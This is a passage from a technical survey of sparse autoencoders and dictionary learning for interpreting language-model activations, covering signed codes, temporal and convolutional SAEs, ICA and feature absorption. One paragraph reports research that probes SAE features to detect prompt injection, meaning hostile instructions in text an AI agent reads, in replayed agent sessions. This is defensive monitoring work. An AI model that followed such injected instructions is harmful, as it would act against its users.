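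Nelson and colleagues used AbsTopK in their identifiable SAE, a variant designed to learn the same dictionary in every training run, and measured the effect of AbsTopK separately. All their dictionaries had 4,096 atoms.

| Data | Error, TopK | Error, AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, independently drawn atoms | 0.447 | 0.318 |
| Synthetic, clustered atoms | 0.357 | 0.303 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 |
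| DINOv2 (images) | 0.217 | 0.235 |

Signed codes reduced the error by 29% and 15% on the synthetic data (they report 30 to 40% in the text) but increased it by 7% and 8% on real activations. The synthetic result is largely due to how they generated the data. The coefficients were equally likely to be positive or negative, so a dictionary with non-negative codes would have needed 8,192 atoms to represent all 4,096 true directions and their opposites. If most features in real activations also took both signs, some of this advantage would probably have carried over.

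The increase on real activations must come from the encoder or from training, because every non-negative code is also a permitted signed code. With the same dictionary, the best signed code is therefore at least as good as the best non-negative one. A one-step encoder can benefit from discarding negative scores, because overlap between atoms produces them. Take d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.8, 0.6) and an encoder equal to the transpose of the dictionary. The activation x = d₂ has the scores −0.8 and 1. With k = 2, TopK discards the negative score and returns the exact code, (0, 1). AbsTopK keeps both scores, which leaves a squared error of 0.64. Training can adjust the encoder to reduce such errors, but AbsTopK cannot discard a score just because it is negative.

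Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain why their results conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues. One possible difference is the auxiliary loss that Nelson and colleagues used to prevent dead atoms, which Zhu and colleagues do not mention using. AbsTopK can activate an atom through a strongly negative score, so it may keep more atoms alive when training has no other way to prevent dead atoms. An auxiliary loss would remove that advantage.

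The two groups also disagree on spurious correlation removal. On Pythia-160M, AbsTopK lowered the score from 0.381 to 0.330. Nelson and colleagues point out that the test removes an atom by setting its coefficient to zero, which has a clearer meaning when zero stands for absence. But for a two-sided concept such as gender, zeroing one signed atom removes both sides, which should help AbsTopK. Finding out which effect is larger would require examining the atoms that the test selects.

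### Why ITDA rarely subtracts

Leask and colleagues report that large negative coefficients are "exceptionally rare" in their dictionary for layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, making up 0.000743% of the total. They do not define "large", although they sort their examples at 2 and −2. They also do not say whether the total includes zeros. If it does, each token has 17,939 coefficients, and a large negative one appears about once every 7.5 tokens. If the total includes only the 40 active atoms per token, one appears about every 3,400 tokens.

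The few texts shown with negative coefficients do not look like opposites of the texts with positive ones. For example, the atom taken from the word "How" had its highest coefficients on questions that begin with "How", but it had coefficients of −3.6 on a sentence about a detox and −2.9 on an offer of free shipping.

ITDA would produce few large negative coefficients even if many features were two-sided, so this does not contradict the case for signed codes. Its atoms are complete activations, and activations from one layer tend to share a large common component. An SAE can represent this component with its decoder's offset, but ITDA has no offset, so its atoms must include the component. Suppose every activation has a common component of 3 and a two-sided quantity that is either 1 or −1, giving (3, 1) or (3, −1). If both are in the dictionary, scaled to length 1, the inner products of (3,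 −1) with them are 2.53 and 3.16. Matching pursuit picks the second atom with a positive coefficient and reconstructs the activation exactly. It reconstructs (3, 1) from the first atom in the same way, so neither side of the quantity needs a negative coefficient.

The order of the picks has a similar effect. The first picks mostly account for the common component, so their coefficients are large and positive. Later coefficients may be negative, but they tend to be smaller because those picks fit a smaller residual. ITDA's figure is therefore weak evidence about the signs of a model's features. A count of how often each AbsTopK atom is active with each sign would be more informative, because those atoms are fitted directions and the offset can absorb the common component. Zhu and colleagues do not report such a count.

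The selection rule also affects the signs of the codes. ITDA picks the atom whose inner product with the residual is largest in absolute value. The rule that Valentin and colleagues print for DB-KSVD picks the atom with the largest signed inner product, so the codes stay non-negative as long as some atom has a positive inner product with the residual. With the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), ITDA's rule reconstructs (−3, 1) exactly in two rounds. The printed DB-KSVD rule picks (0, 1) first and then makes no further progress, which leaves a squared error of 9.

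The printed rule also complicates the dictionary update, because reversing the signs of an atom and all its coefficients gives the same fit. Standard K-SVD can ignore this because its pursuit step compares the absolute values of inner products. Under the printed rule, a reversed atom would have negative inner products with the samples it was just fitted to, and the next round of pursuit would not select it. The implementation therefore has to choose the sign that makes most of the atom's coefficients positive.

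## Shift-invariance: coordinates, token positions and layers

An edge in a photograph looks much the same wherever it appears. Signal-processing methods often build this into the dictionary, so that one learned pattern can occur anywhere in an image or a recording. In a transformer, a pattern could conceivably shift along the coordinates of an activation, the token positions, or the layers.

### Convolutional dictionary learning

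Let s be a signal of T numbers, such as a sound recording. Convolutional dictionary learning looks for m short patterns d₁ to d_m, each w numbers long, and gives every pattern a coefficient at every position:

minimise ‖s − Σⱼ dⱼ ∗ zⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖zⱼ‖₁, where (dⱼ ∗ zⱼ)[t] = Σ_τ dⱼ[τ] zⱼ[t − τ].

Here zⱼ is a list of coefficients, and a non-zero zⱼ[t] places a copy of pattern j at position t. For example, the pattern (1, 2), with a coefficient of 1 at position 2 and a coefficient of 3 at position 5, produces the signal (0, 1, 2, 0, 3, 6, 0).

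This is an ordinary sparse dictionary whose atoms are all the shifted copies of a few patterns. For a one-second sound of 16,000 samples, 100 patterns of 400 samples each contain 40,000 learned numbers and generate 1.56 million atoms. Storing those atoms separately would take 25 billion numbers. Sharing each pattern across shifts also helps learning, because every occurrence contributes to the same estimate.

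Including shifted copies of each atom makes the dictionary more coherent. A normalized flat pattern of ten equal numbers has an inner product of 0.9 with its copy shifted by one place, so the classical guarantee covers only codes with a single active atom.

The image dictionaries of Mairal and colleagues use the same atoms for every patch but code each patch separately, so an edge that can appear at several positions within a patch needs several atoms.

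### Coordinates have no order

Shifting an atom along the coordinates of an activation makes sense only if neighbouring coordinates are related. Neighbouring coordinates in the residual stream are unrelated because the coordinates have no special role.

Reordering the coordinates makes no difference to the model, but it can change which atoms are shifted copies of each other. For example, (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 2, 0) are shifted copies, but swapping the first two coordinates turns them into (2, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 2, 0), which are not. A convolutional dictionary along the coordinate axis would therefore depend on an arbitrary numbering. The neurons inside an MLP have individual roles, but their numbering is just as arbitrary.

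### The same atoms for every token

Tokens do have an order. A convolutional dictionary along this axis would give each atom w vectors, one for each of w successive tokens:

x_t ≈ Σⱼ Σ_τ d_{j,τ} z_{j,t−τ}.

A standard SAE is the case w = 1. It uses the same atoms at every position, but each atom covers only one token. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which trains SAEs on diffusion language models, follows the usual practice of flattening a batch of B texts with T tokens each into B·T separate training examples.

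This loses less than it would in an image, because attention has already moved information between tokens before the SAE encodes them. The atom that Yun and colleagues found for measurements such as "56 inches (140 cm)" is a single direction, yet it responds to a pattern several words long. Longer atoms would also make the dictionary larger. With w = 8, a dictionary of 16,384 atoms for Gemma-2-2B would contain 302 million numbers instead of 38 million.

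Crosscoders are the closest existing design to an atom with several vectors. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) describes them as jointly decomposing activations from different layers, models or context positions, with a separate decoder for each source. That paper uses a crosscoder to compare two models rather than to span tokens.

### Are activations alike at every position?

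Sharing atoms across positions works best if activations are stationary, meaning that their statistics do not depend on where in the text a token stands. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show how the SAE loss builds in a stronger assumption. The loss is a sum over tokens, so minimising it is the same as maximising a product with one factor per token. Read as a statement of probability, the sparsity penalty becomes

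P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T),

with the same distribution P at every position. Under this prior, the codes of neighbouring tokens are independent, and the number of active atoms does not change systematically through the text.

They then compared activations from two language models with an artificial stationary signal. The intrinsic dimension of the activations, a rough count of the directions in which they vary locally, rose steadily with token position, while that of the artificial signal stayed nearly constant. The correlation between an activation and earlier ones also depended on position. Up to 80% of an activation's variance lay in the space spanned by the previous 500 activations, whereas 500 random directions would capture only 22% in a space with as many dimensions as Gemma-2-2B's.

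The assumption is false, but it is less damaging than it sounds because it is only a prior, which the data can override. If ten successive tokens all contain the direction for "biology", an ordinary SAE can activate its biology atom on all ten, although the loss does not reward reusing the same atom across tokens. The assumption of constant sparsity matters most for TopK, because BatchTopK and JumpReLU can use more atoms on later tokens.

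Lubana and colleagues prove that if the number of active atoms, k, is no larger than the local dimension and the reconstruction error is low, some nearby activations must get different sets of active atoms. A smooth change in the text can then look like a series of abrupt switches in the code.

Some position effects come from the model's design. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so part of every activation depends on position. Pythia and Gemma instead encode position inside attention.

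The first token is a special case because, in many transformers, its activation is far longer than the rest. If it is 50 times as long, its squared length is 2,500 times that of an ordinary token, so in a text of 1,024 tokens it outweighs all the others combined in an unnormalised squared error. Scaling every activation to length 1, as Gao and colleagues do, removes this imbalance, but leaving the first token out of training is simpler.

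### Slow and fast features

Some features last longer than others. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured this in ordinary SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. After an atom fired, they tracked how strongly later activations still pointed along its direction, compared with the average. As a control, they joined sentences from different documents, which keeps each sentence intact but removes the shared subject.

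The signal faded more slowly in real documents than in the control, and the rate varied widely between atoms. Adding a weighted copy of an earlier token's code to the reconstruction also reduced the error on real documents. This gain shrank as the distance between the tokens grew, and vanished when the earlier codes came from the shuffled text. So standard SAEs leave some predictable structure in their errors that depends on the whole document, not just the sentence.

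### Temporal SAEs

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) reserves 20% of the atoms for slowly changing content. As in Matryoshka training, these high-level atoms must also reconstruct the activation on their own. An extra loss rewards similarity between the high-level codes of adjacent tokens, relative to their similarity with the codes of other pairs in the batch. Without the comparison to other pairs, the model could satisfy this loss by giving every token the same high-level code.

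On Gemma-2-2B, with 16,000 atoms and k = 20, the temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, the same as a Matryoshka SAE and one percentage point less than BatchTopK. Its high-level atoms scored 0.10 on a measure of the largest jumps between adjacent tokens, where lower is smoother, and its low-level atoms scored 0.15. Probes predicted the subject of a question much better from the temporal SAE's codes than from those of the other SAEs, with little or no loss on parts of speech.

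The choice of pairs affects what the atoms represent. On Pythia-160M, pairing each token with a random one from up to about 25 tokens back, instead of its neighbour, raised accuracy at identifying a token's source text by 0.11 but lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 0.10. Replacing the comparison with a plain penalty on changes lowered accuracy on subject by 0.07 and on source text by 0.10.

### Learning how long each atom lasts

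Luo and colleagues object to fixing the slow group in advance. Their persistent SAE gives every atom its own coefficient λⱼ between 0 and 0.999, and carries a state from token to token:

h_{j,t} = λⱼ h_{j,t−1} + (1 − λⱼ) a_{j,t}.

Here a_t is an ordinary BatchTopK code, and the decoder reconstructs x_t from the state h_t. Unrolling the recurrence gives

x_t ≈ Σⱼ Σ_τ (1 − λⱼ)λⱼ^τ dⱼ a_{j,t−τ},

plus the decoder's offset. This is a convolutional dictionary in which each pattern is one direction that fades at a learned rate. It adds a single parameter per atom. At λⱼ = 0.9 the contribution halves every 6.6 tokens, and at 0.999 every 693.

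Most of the learned atoms are fast, and a few are slow. The table shows Luo and colleagues' results on Gemma-2-2B. "Slow" atoms are the 1% with the highest λⱼ, and "fast" atoms are the 50% with the lowest. For the temporal SAE, the labels refer to its preset groups instead.

| SAE | Variance explained | Jumps between tokens (lower is smoother) | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
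| Matryoshka | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Temporal | 0.70 | slow 0.10, fast 0.15 | slow 0.85, fast 0.86 |
| Persistent | 0.73 | slow 0.03, fast 0.18 | slow 0.79, fast 0.89 |

The slow atoms are smooth partly because the measure applies to the state, which is a running average. Their lower interpretability score is unsurprising, since the test describes an atom from the individual tokens where it fires, and slow atoms tend to fire on punctuation and conjunctions. A better test of their content is whether they reveal the subject of a text. A subject probe using atoms chosen by λⱼ alone was nearly as good as one using atoms chosen with the subject labels.

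In temporal SAEs on Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues measured larger jumps for the low-level atoms (0.17) than for the high-level ones (0.09). Luo and colleagues found the reverse, with 0.11 for the low-level atoms and 0.18 for the high-level ones. They also found no clear difference between the preset groups in how long their signals lasted. A loss on adjacent tokens may therefore not reliably produce atoms that track a whole document.

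Luo and colleagues also tested whether slow atoms help detect prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions in text that an AI agent reads. They replayed recorded agent sessions through Gemma-2-2B and trained a probe at the end of the untrusted text. Fast atoms and ordinary SAEs detected the injection best at that point, but their accuracy fell towards chance over the next 350 tokens, while the slow atoms' state kept more of the signal.

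Some of that memory belongs to the SAE and not to the language model, because the SAE's state retains old codes whatever the model does. An intervention gives better evidence about the model. Adding the slow atoms' directions to Gemma's activation affected its answer about whether an injection had occurred more strongly and consistently than adding directions from the other SAEs. The model can evidently use these directions, though the test concerns the monitor and not the agent that read the injected text.

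### Separating the predictable part

Lubana and colleagues split each activation more radically. Their Temporal Feature Analysis writes

x_t ≈ D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}),

where an attention module computes the predictable code z_p from earlier tokens and an ordinary sparse encoder computes the novel code z_n from what remains. Only the novel code has to be sparse. Trained on a billion Gemma-2-2B activations, the method explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as BatchTopK.

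They also split the activations into slowly and quickly changing parts and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely each code resembled each part.

| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |

In 50 synthetic stories, tokens from the same event had much more similar predictable codes than tokens from different events. Ordinary SAE codes showed little of this grouping. In another test, the model read a random walk over a small graph of words, and the researchers replaced part of its final activation with the predictable code of a different word. The next-word predictions changed as the graph implied for four of the nine words. No other code produced this change for any word.

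However, the predictable code is dense, so it does not show which few features are present. According to Luo and colleagues, the attention module also adds about a billion parameters at a dictionary size where their own method adds 16,000. On web text, the predictable part supplied 80% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 17% of the variance by itself, compared with 66% for the novel part. Lubana and colleagues attribute this to the predictable part changing slowly. Another possible explanation is that much of the predictable part is the same for all tokens, in which case an SAE could simply store it in its offset.

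### One code for a whole passage

A third approach averages the activations across tokens before encoding them. If one feature is active on every token of a 128-token passage and another is equally strong but active on only one token, the average keeps the first at full strength and shrinks the second to 1/128 of its strength. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains SAEs on these averages, so their atoms describe a span as a whole rather than its individual tokens.

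*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two passage-level dictionaries trained on a middle layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Each has 65,536 atoms, with an average of 128 active, and the passages are 32 to 512 tokens long. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average activation of a passage. Cross-Chunk predicts the average activation of the neighbouring passage in the same document, which favours shared subject matter over wording.

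In a random sample of 1,000, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's atoms represented a stable concept that surface wording alone could not explain, compared with 17.2% for a BatchTopK SAE trained on single tokens. Cross-Chunk was best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words, placing the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a temporal SAE. When the researchers removed cue words such as "wait" from reasoning texts, Mean-Chunk still detected 66% of backtracking cases, while both token-level SAEs detected less than 5%.

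These tasks concern whole passages, so they suit passage-level codes. Averaging discards each feature's position, which a researcher needs to trace how the model computed a particular word. Cross-Chunk's atoms reflect the computation even less directly, because training selects them for what they predict about other text.

### How many samples is a batch worth?

Correlation between tokens also affects the streaming methods. If the correlation between two tokens falls by a factor ρ with each step apart, an average over n consecutive tokens is about as accurate as one over

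n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent tokens. For n = 4,096, that is 4,096 at ρ = 0, 216 at ρ = 0.9 and 21 at ρ = 0.99. A batch of consecutive tokens may therefore be ample for a fast feature and nearly useless for a slow one.

Shuffling fixes most of this within a batch. If a feature stays constant throughout each 1,024-token text, four consecutive texts provide only four independent observations of it, while 4,096 tokens drawn at random from a thousand texts provide about 800.

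Shuffling does not add texts to the dataset. A billion tokens in texts of this length come from about a million texts. A subject that appears in one text in 100,000 would appear in about ten of them, which might supply 10,000 activations. The running totals A and B would include 10,000 uses of the subject's atom, but anything else the ten texts have in common would not average out.

The same applies to K-SVD. The earlier estimate that 320 samples determine an atom to within an inner product of 0.99 assumed that the unexplained part varied randomly from sample to sample. If the samples come from ten texts and the unexplained part is constant within each text, the inner product falls to 0.82. Counting distinct texts per atom, as well as activations, would reveal this problem.

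Shorter texts provide more independent contexts for the same number of tokens, but they rule out features that take longer to develop. Methods that use token order face a similar trade-off. Bhalla and colleagues shuffle pairs of neighbouring tokens, so they lose little variety. Luo and colleagues need contiguous sequences of 256 tokens, so a batch of 4,096 tokens would hold only 16 sequences.

### Does a direction keep its meaning across layers?

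The residual stream is a running sum, so a direction that an early layer writes stays until a later layer cancels it. This is some reason to share a dictionary across layers, as Yun and colleagues did for BERT.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, tested the idea by training a single TopK SAE on all the layers of a model, using each layer's activation as a separate example. They expected an atom to switch on at some layer and stay on afterwards. To check, they measured the variance of the layer at which an atom is active, weighting layers by the atom's coefficients.

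Across ten million tokens, individual atoms were active at many different layers. The variance in the layer at which an atom was active averaged 54 to 88% of the total variance over all atoms, depending on the model. For a single token, the variance was only about 1 to 10% of that atom's variance across all tokens. In a 12-layer model with activity spread evenly over the layers, ratios of 70% and 5% would mean a standard deviation of 2.9 layers across tokens but 0.6 of a layer for one token. An atom is thus active at different layers for different tokens, but seldom stays active as a given token moves through the model.

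One explanation is that the model expresses the same feature in different directions at different layers. The researchers tested this with the tuned lens, a set of learned linear maps that translate each layer's activations into the form used by the last layer. If the explanation were right, atoms should stay active across more layers after this translation. They did, but only modestly, and the spread across tokens fell to between 37 and 41%.

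The activation rule may account for some of the result. Activation norms grow with depth, and the SAE standardises each activation before encoding it. A component that stays constant in the residual stream therefore becomes smaller after standardisation, and can drop out of the top 32 even though it is still present. Recording the scores of atoms just below the cut-off would show how often this happens.

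Training one multi-layer SAE takes about as much compute as training a separate SAE for every layer. Its reconstructions also have to preserve the model's predictions, but substituting them at one layer raised the prediction loss by 0.40 to 0.57 on five Pythia models and by 1.48 on Gemma 2 2B, which is a severe loss of accuracy.

Lawson and colleagues considered joining the activations from all layers into one vector and representing it with a single code. They rejected this because a single code cannot show at which layer a feature appears. Gemma Scope 2 uses the approach they rejected for its cross-layer dictionaries, even though it requires more parameters.

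Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, propose linking layers through the way features change. They treat depth as time and require that a feature, after passing through a layer, can still be written as a combination of the dictionary's features, a condition absent from the ordinary SAE loss. Adding a penalty for violating this condition reduced the distance between the dynamics estimated from two halves of the data by 41% at the same sparsity. But the components their method identifies predicted the effects of removing parts of GPT-2's computation less well than principal components did, and Dhor and Chen do not claim that these components are readable. Their formal model also applies the same update rule at every layer, although each layer of a transformer has its own weights. It therefore still assumes shift-invariance, but in the rule that changes the features rather than in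 the features themselves.

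## Independence: features that occur together

Many features of language occur together. For example, a text about dogs is also about animals. The usual sparsity penalties, however, treat each feature as unrelated to the others. Independent component analysis (ICA), an older method from signal processing, makes a stronger form of the same assumption.

### Independent component analysis

ICA models each activation as x = As, where the entries of s, called sources, vary independently of one another and the matrix A mixes them. FastICA, a standard algorithm, recovers the sources in three steps:

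1. Subtract the mean activation.
2. Whiten the data, which means rescaling it so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Find the rotation that makes the coordinates look as unlike a Gaussian distribution as possible.

The last step works because a mixture of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. Excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, is zero for a Gaussian. A feature that is on for 1% of tokens and off for the rest has an excess kurtosis of 95. For two such features, the excess kurtosis along the direction halfway between them is 47.5, so a search for heavy tails moves from that direction towards one of the features. If the sources were Gaussian, every rotation would give the same distribution and ICA could not separate them.

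Standard ICA returns at most d directions for a d-dimensional activation x, because whitening leaves at most d coordinates and a rotation cannot add more. Each source is also a linear function of x, so at most d sources can be linearly independent. Principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by variance, has the same limit.

### The prior inside the L1 penalty

Sparse coding makes a weaker assumption of independence. Suppose the coefficients of a code are independent, each with the density

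P(z_j) = (1/2b) exp(−|z_j|/b),

and the activation is Dz plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each coordinate. The most probable code for x then minimises

‖x − Dz‖²/(2σ²) + Σⱼ |z_j|/b.

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the lasso, with λ = 2σ²/b. The L1 penalty is a sum over atoms because the prior is a product over atoms. For non-negative codes, an exponential prior gives the same result. Lawson and colleagues therefore describe SAEs as ICA with an added noise model.

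The assumption is weaker than in ICA because the data can override it, as with the prior across tokens that Lubana and colleagues describe. But the L1 penalty is not reduced when one feature predicts another. If the prior included the rule that all dogs are animals, "animal" would add no penalty once "dog" was active. Under the L1 prior, it adds as much as it would on any other token. The same is true of a penalty on the number of active atoms, and in effect of TopK, where "animal" would use up one of the k places.

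### ICA and PCA against sparse autoencoders

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared SAEs with ICA, PCA, random directions and the original coordinates on the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M. They scored 150 directions per method by automated interpretability. ICA was the best of the alternatives to the SAE. The SAE's atoms scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, about the same as ICA in layer 4, and only slightly higher than the alternatives in the final layer.

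The SAE's offsets keep an atom inactive unless its score is high, while a PCA direction is active for everything on one side of the origin. This apparently favored the SAE, but limiting ICA and PCA to the SAE's number of active directions per token removed only a small part of the gap. SAEs with fewer than 512 atoms also scored about as well as larger ones, so their lead on this measure did not depend on having more atoms than dimensions.

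Cunningham and colleagues suggest that ICA did comparatively well because interpretable directions have heavy tails. Across their dictionaries, interpretability had a correlation of 0.20 with skew and 0.15 with kurtosis (their text gives 0.19 and 0.24). Its correlation with variance, which PCA uses, was only 0.02. These correlations are weak, but they favour ICA's criterion over PCA's.

Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that this comparison underestimated ICA because it used an unoptimised FastICA implementation that is unreliable on language-model activations. They first scaled every activation to length 1, as Gao and colleagues did for SAEs. On a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, this raised the number of layers where FastICA converged from 2 to 8 out of 12. A looser convergence test, which tolerates a few unstable components, raised it to 10.

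They then tested ICA on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. It was competitive with public SAEs on sparse probing and consistently better than PCA and ITDA. It also beat the SAEs at disrupting one concept while leaving others alone when the number of edited components was small to medium. ICA seems a good method for a first look at a layer, since it needs a million activations and no gradient descent. It cannot replace a large dictionary for finding rare or specific features, because it returns at most 2,304 directions for Gemma.

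Liu and Han found that ICA directions often responded strongly to many tokens related to a concept, while SAE atoms more often responded to isolated tokens. Such narrow atoms are a likely result of the independence assumption.

### One atom for two features

Suppose the model represents "animal" by the direction (1, 0) and "dog" by (0, 1). "Dog" never occurs without "animal", so "animal" is the parent feature and "dog" is its child. If we ignore any direction specific to cats, a cat token has the activation (1, 0) and a dog token has (1, 1). The table compares two dictionaries with two atoms each. The first has an atom for each feature, and the second replaces the "dog" atom with a merged atom, (0.71, 0.71).

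| Token | Code with separate atoms | L1, L0 | Code with the merged atom | L1, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | animal 1 | 1, 1 | animal 1 | 1, 1 |
| Dog | animal 1, dog 1 | 2, 2 | merged 1.41 | 1.41, 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both tokens exactly, but the merged atom lowers either penalty on dog tokens. The objective is therefore lower for the second dictionary, in which the "animal" atom is inactive on dog tokens. This changes only the code. The model still represents dogs as animals, and their activations still have a first coordinate of 1.

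A one-layer encoder can produce these codes. The "animal" atom needs the encoder row (1, −1), which gives 1 for a cat token and 0 for a dog token. Matching pursuit also produces them without training. For a dog token, it picks the merged atom, which has the larger inner product (1.41 against 1) and leaves no residual.

The merger works only because "dog" never appears without "animal". If the two features were independent, some tokens would have the activation (0, 1). To represent them, the second dictionary would need 1.41 times the merged atom minus 1 times "animal". This is impossible with non-negative codes, and even with signed codes the L1 norm would be 2.41.

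ICA has a related problem because whitening makes all of its outputs uncorrelated. If 20% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern dogs, the "animal" and "dog" features have a correlation of 0.67, so ICA cannot return both. "Dog" and "other animal" have a correlation of only −0.11, which is much closer to what ICA assumes.

### Measuring absorption and splitting

The "animal" atom's failure to activate on dogs is called absorption. In feature splitting, several specific atoms replace the general one entirely. For example, when Bricken and colleagues trained larger dictionaries, separate atoms for digits, letters and encoded ASCII text replaced a single atom for base64, a way of encoding data as text.

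The standard test for absorption uses words' first letters, because every word that starts with S is a strict case of a child ("short") implying a parent ("starts with S"). It has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations to find the direction for the letter.
2. Use sparse probing to find the letter's main atoms.
3. Look at words that the probe classifies correctly but the main atoms miss, and check whether another atom supplies the letter's direction.

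The exact criteria vary. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a case as full absorption if all the main atoms are off and one other atom both has a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe direction and accounts for at least 40% of the activation's projection onto it. The merged atom above would qualify, since it has a cosine similarity of 0.71 and accounts for the whole projection.

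David Chanin and colleagues, who introduced the test in 2024, confirmed the third step by removing atoms and measuring the effect on the model. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that SAEBench instead measures each atom's contribution to the probe direction, which works more consistently across layers. However, this score doesn't show whether the model uses the absorbing atom.

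To detect splitting, *Tree SAE* (2026) follows Chanin and colleagues and checks whether a probe improves when it can use more atoms. A gain of more than 0.03 in the probe's F1 score counts as a split.

Absorption rates depend on the letter, the sparsity and the training method. *C²R* (2026) reports rates below 10% for the rare letters Q, J and X in a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, similar to or lower than those for the common letters C and S. Across all 26 letters, absorption rose slightly with frequency (rank correlation 0.40, p = 0.04). These rates come from a test of whether the paper's penalty against absorption also works for rare features, so they probably understate absorption in ordinary SAEs.

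*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) reports that SAEBench results show more absorption when fewer atoms are active. The example would predict this, because a tighter limit on active atoms makes it more valuable to use one fewer. Because of absorption, a detector built on a single general atom can miss whole categories of input, even if the atom's description is accurate for the texts that activate it.

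### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, generalises the example. He derives a condition that any two atoms must meet at an optimum of the L1 objective with non-negative codes. Let θ be the angle between atoms i and j, and let z̄_j be the average coefficient of atom j. If atom j is sometimes off, the condition is that −cos θ must lie within the range of

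z_j/z̄_j − 1

over the tokens where atom i is off.

If atom i is "animal" and atom j is "dog", then "dog" is always zero when "animal" is zero. The expression then only takes the value −1, so cos θ must be 1 and the two atoms must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain an atom that is active only when a different atom is active.

Absorption satisfies the condition. Suppose 10% of all tokens concern dogs. After absorption, the "animal" atom is off on those tokens, while the merged atom has a coefficient of 1.41 on them and an average of 0.141 over all tokens. The expression ranges from −1 to 9, which allows any angle. Splitting also satisfies the condition, because the specific atoms are never active together. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting in which one of the specific categories is "none of the others".

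A second condition concerns features missing from the dictionary. If it has an atom for "dog" but none for "labrador", the "dog" atom must point partly along the labrador direction, even if the model's directions for the two features are perpendicular. The description "dog" would then fit the atom well, but editing the atom would also change the activation along the labrador direction.

Merging features keeps reducing the L1 penalty, however many are combined. By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, so one atom pointing straight at an activation always has a lower L1 penalty than several atoms pointing in different directions. For 32 perpendicular features of strength 1, the penalty falls from 32 to 5.7. With an unlimited number of atoms, the optimum is the uninformative dictionary that Karvonen and colleagues warn about, with one atom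 per activation. A limited dictionary has to use its atoms for combinations that recur, and a wider one has room for more of them. This explains why splitting continues as dictionaries grow, and it means that the atoms at any one width are not an inventory of the model's features.

Dorrell tested the first condition on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. He found no violations among the about 14 million ordered pairs formed from 3,700 sufficiently active atoms. He did find violations when he applied the same SAE to other layers, to French or German Wikipedia, or to code. On French text, for example, an atom for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical atom was, which had not been true of the English training data.

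The absence of parent-child pairs in a trained SAE is therefore not evidence that the model lacks hierarchies. Dorrell notes that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that they describe an ideal solver rather than any particular encoder. The GPT-2 test gives some evidence that the conditions also apply to trained encoders, but it covers only one ordinary ReLU SAE.

### When many children are active at once

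The merged atom wins when one child is active at a time. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study what happens when k children of the same parent are active together. Each child has the direction v + αr_i, where v is the shared parent direction and the r_i are perpendicular to v and to one another. An atom for each active child reconstructs the activation exactly at a cost of λk. A single parent atom costs λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. The parent is cheaper if

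λ > α²k/(k − 1).

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two active children and 0.33 with four. With one active child there is no threshold, because the child's atom incurs the same sparsity penalty as the parent's and leaves no error. Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean that the parent's atom replaces the children's, which is the reverse of the usual meaning. The same objective can remove either the general atom or the specific ones, depending on the data.

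In trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data, the switch came within one step of the predicted sparsity in 12 of 16 settings. The researchers also tested the theory on families of words in Pythia-160M, measuring how much better the dictionary matched the parent's direction than the children's. On families not used to develop this measure, it correlated negatively with the predicted threshold, as expected (−0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11). But adding a child's direction to the model's activations changed the model's predictions as much as adding the parent's did. The results are therefore evidence about the space a family occupies and don't show that the model uses a distinct parent atom.

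### Where training gets stuck

According to Dorrell's result, the best dictionary splits hierarchies. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that training may stop at a worse one. Their smallest example has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur together, and two atoms, only one of which may be active at a time. The first atom's encoder row is (1, 1) and its decoder direction is (½, ½), so it responds to both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½). The second atom is dead. The total squared error is 1, whereas one atom per feature would give zero.

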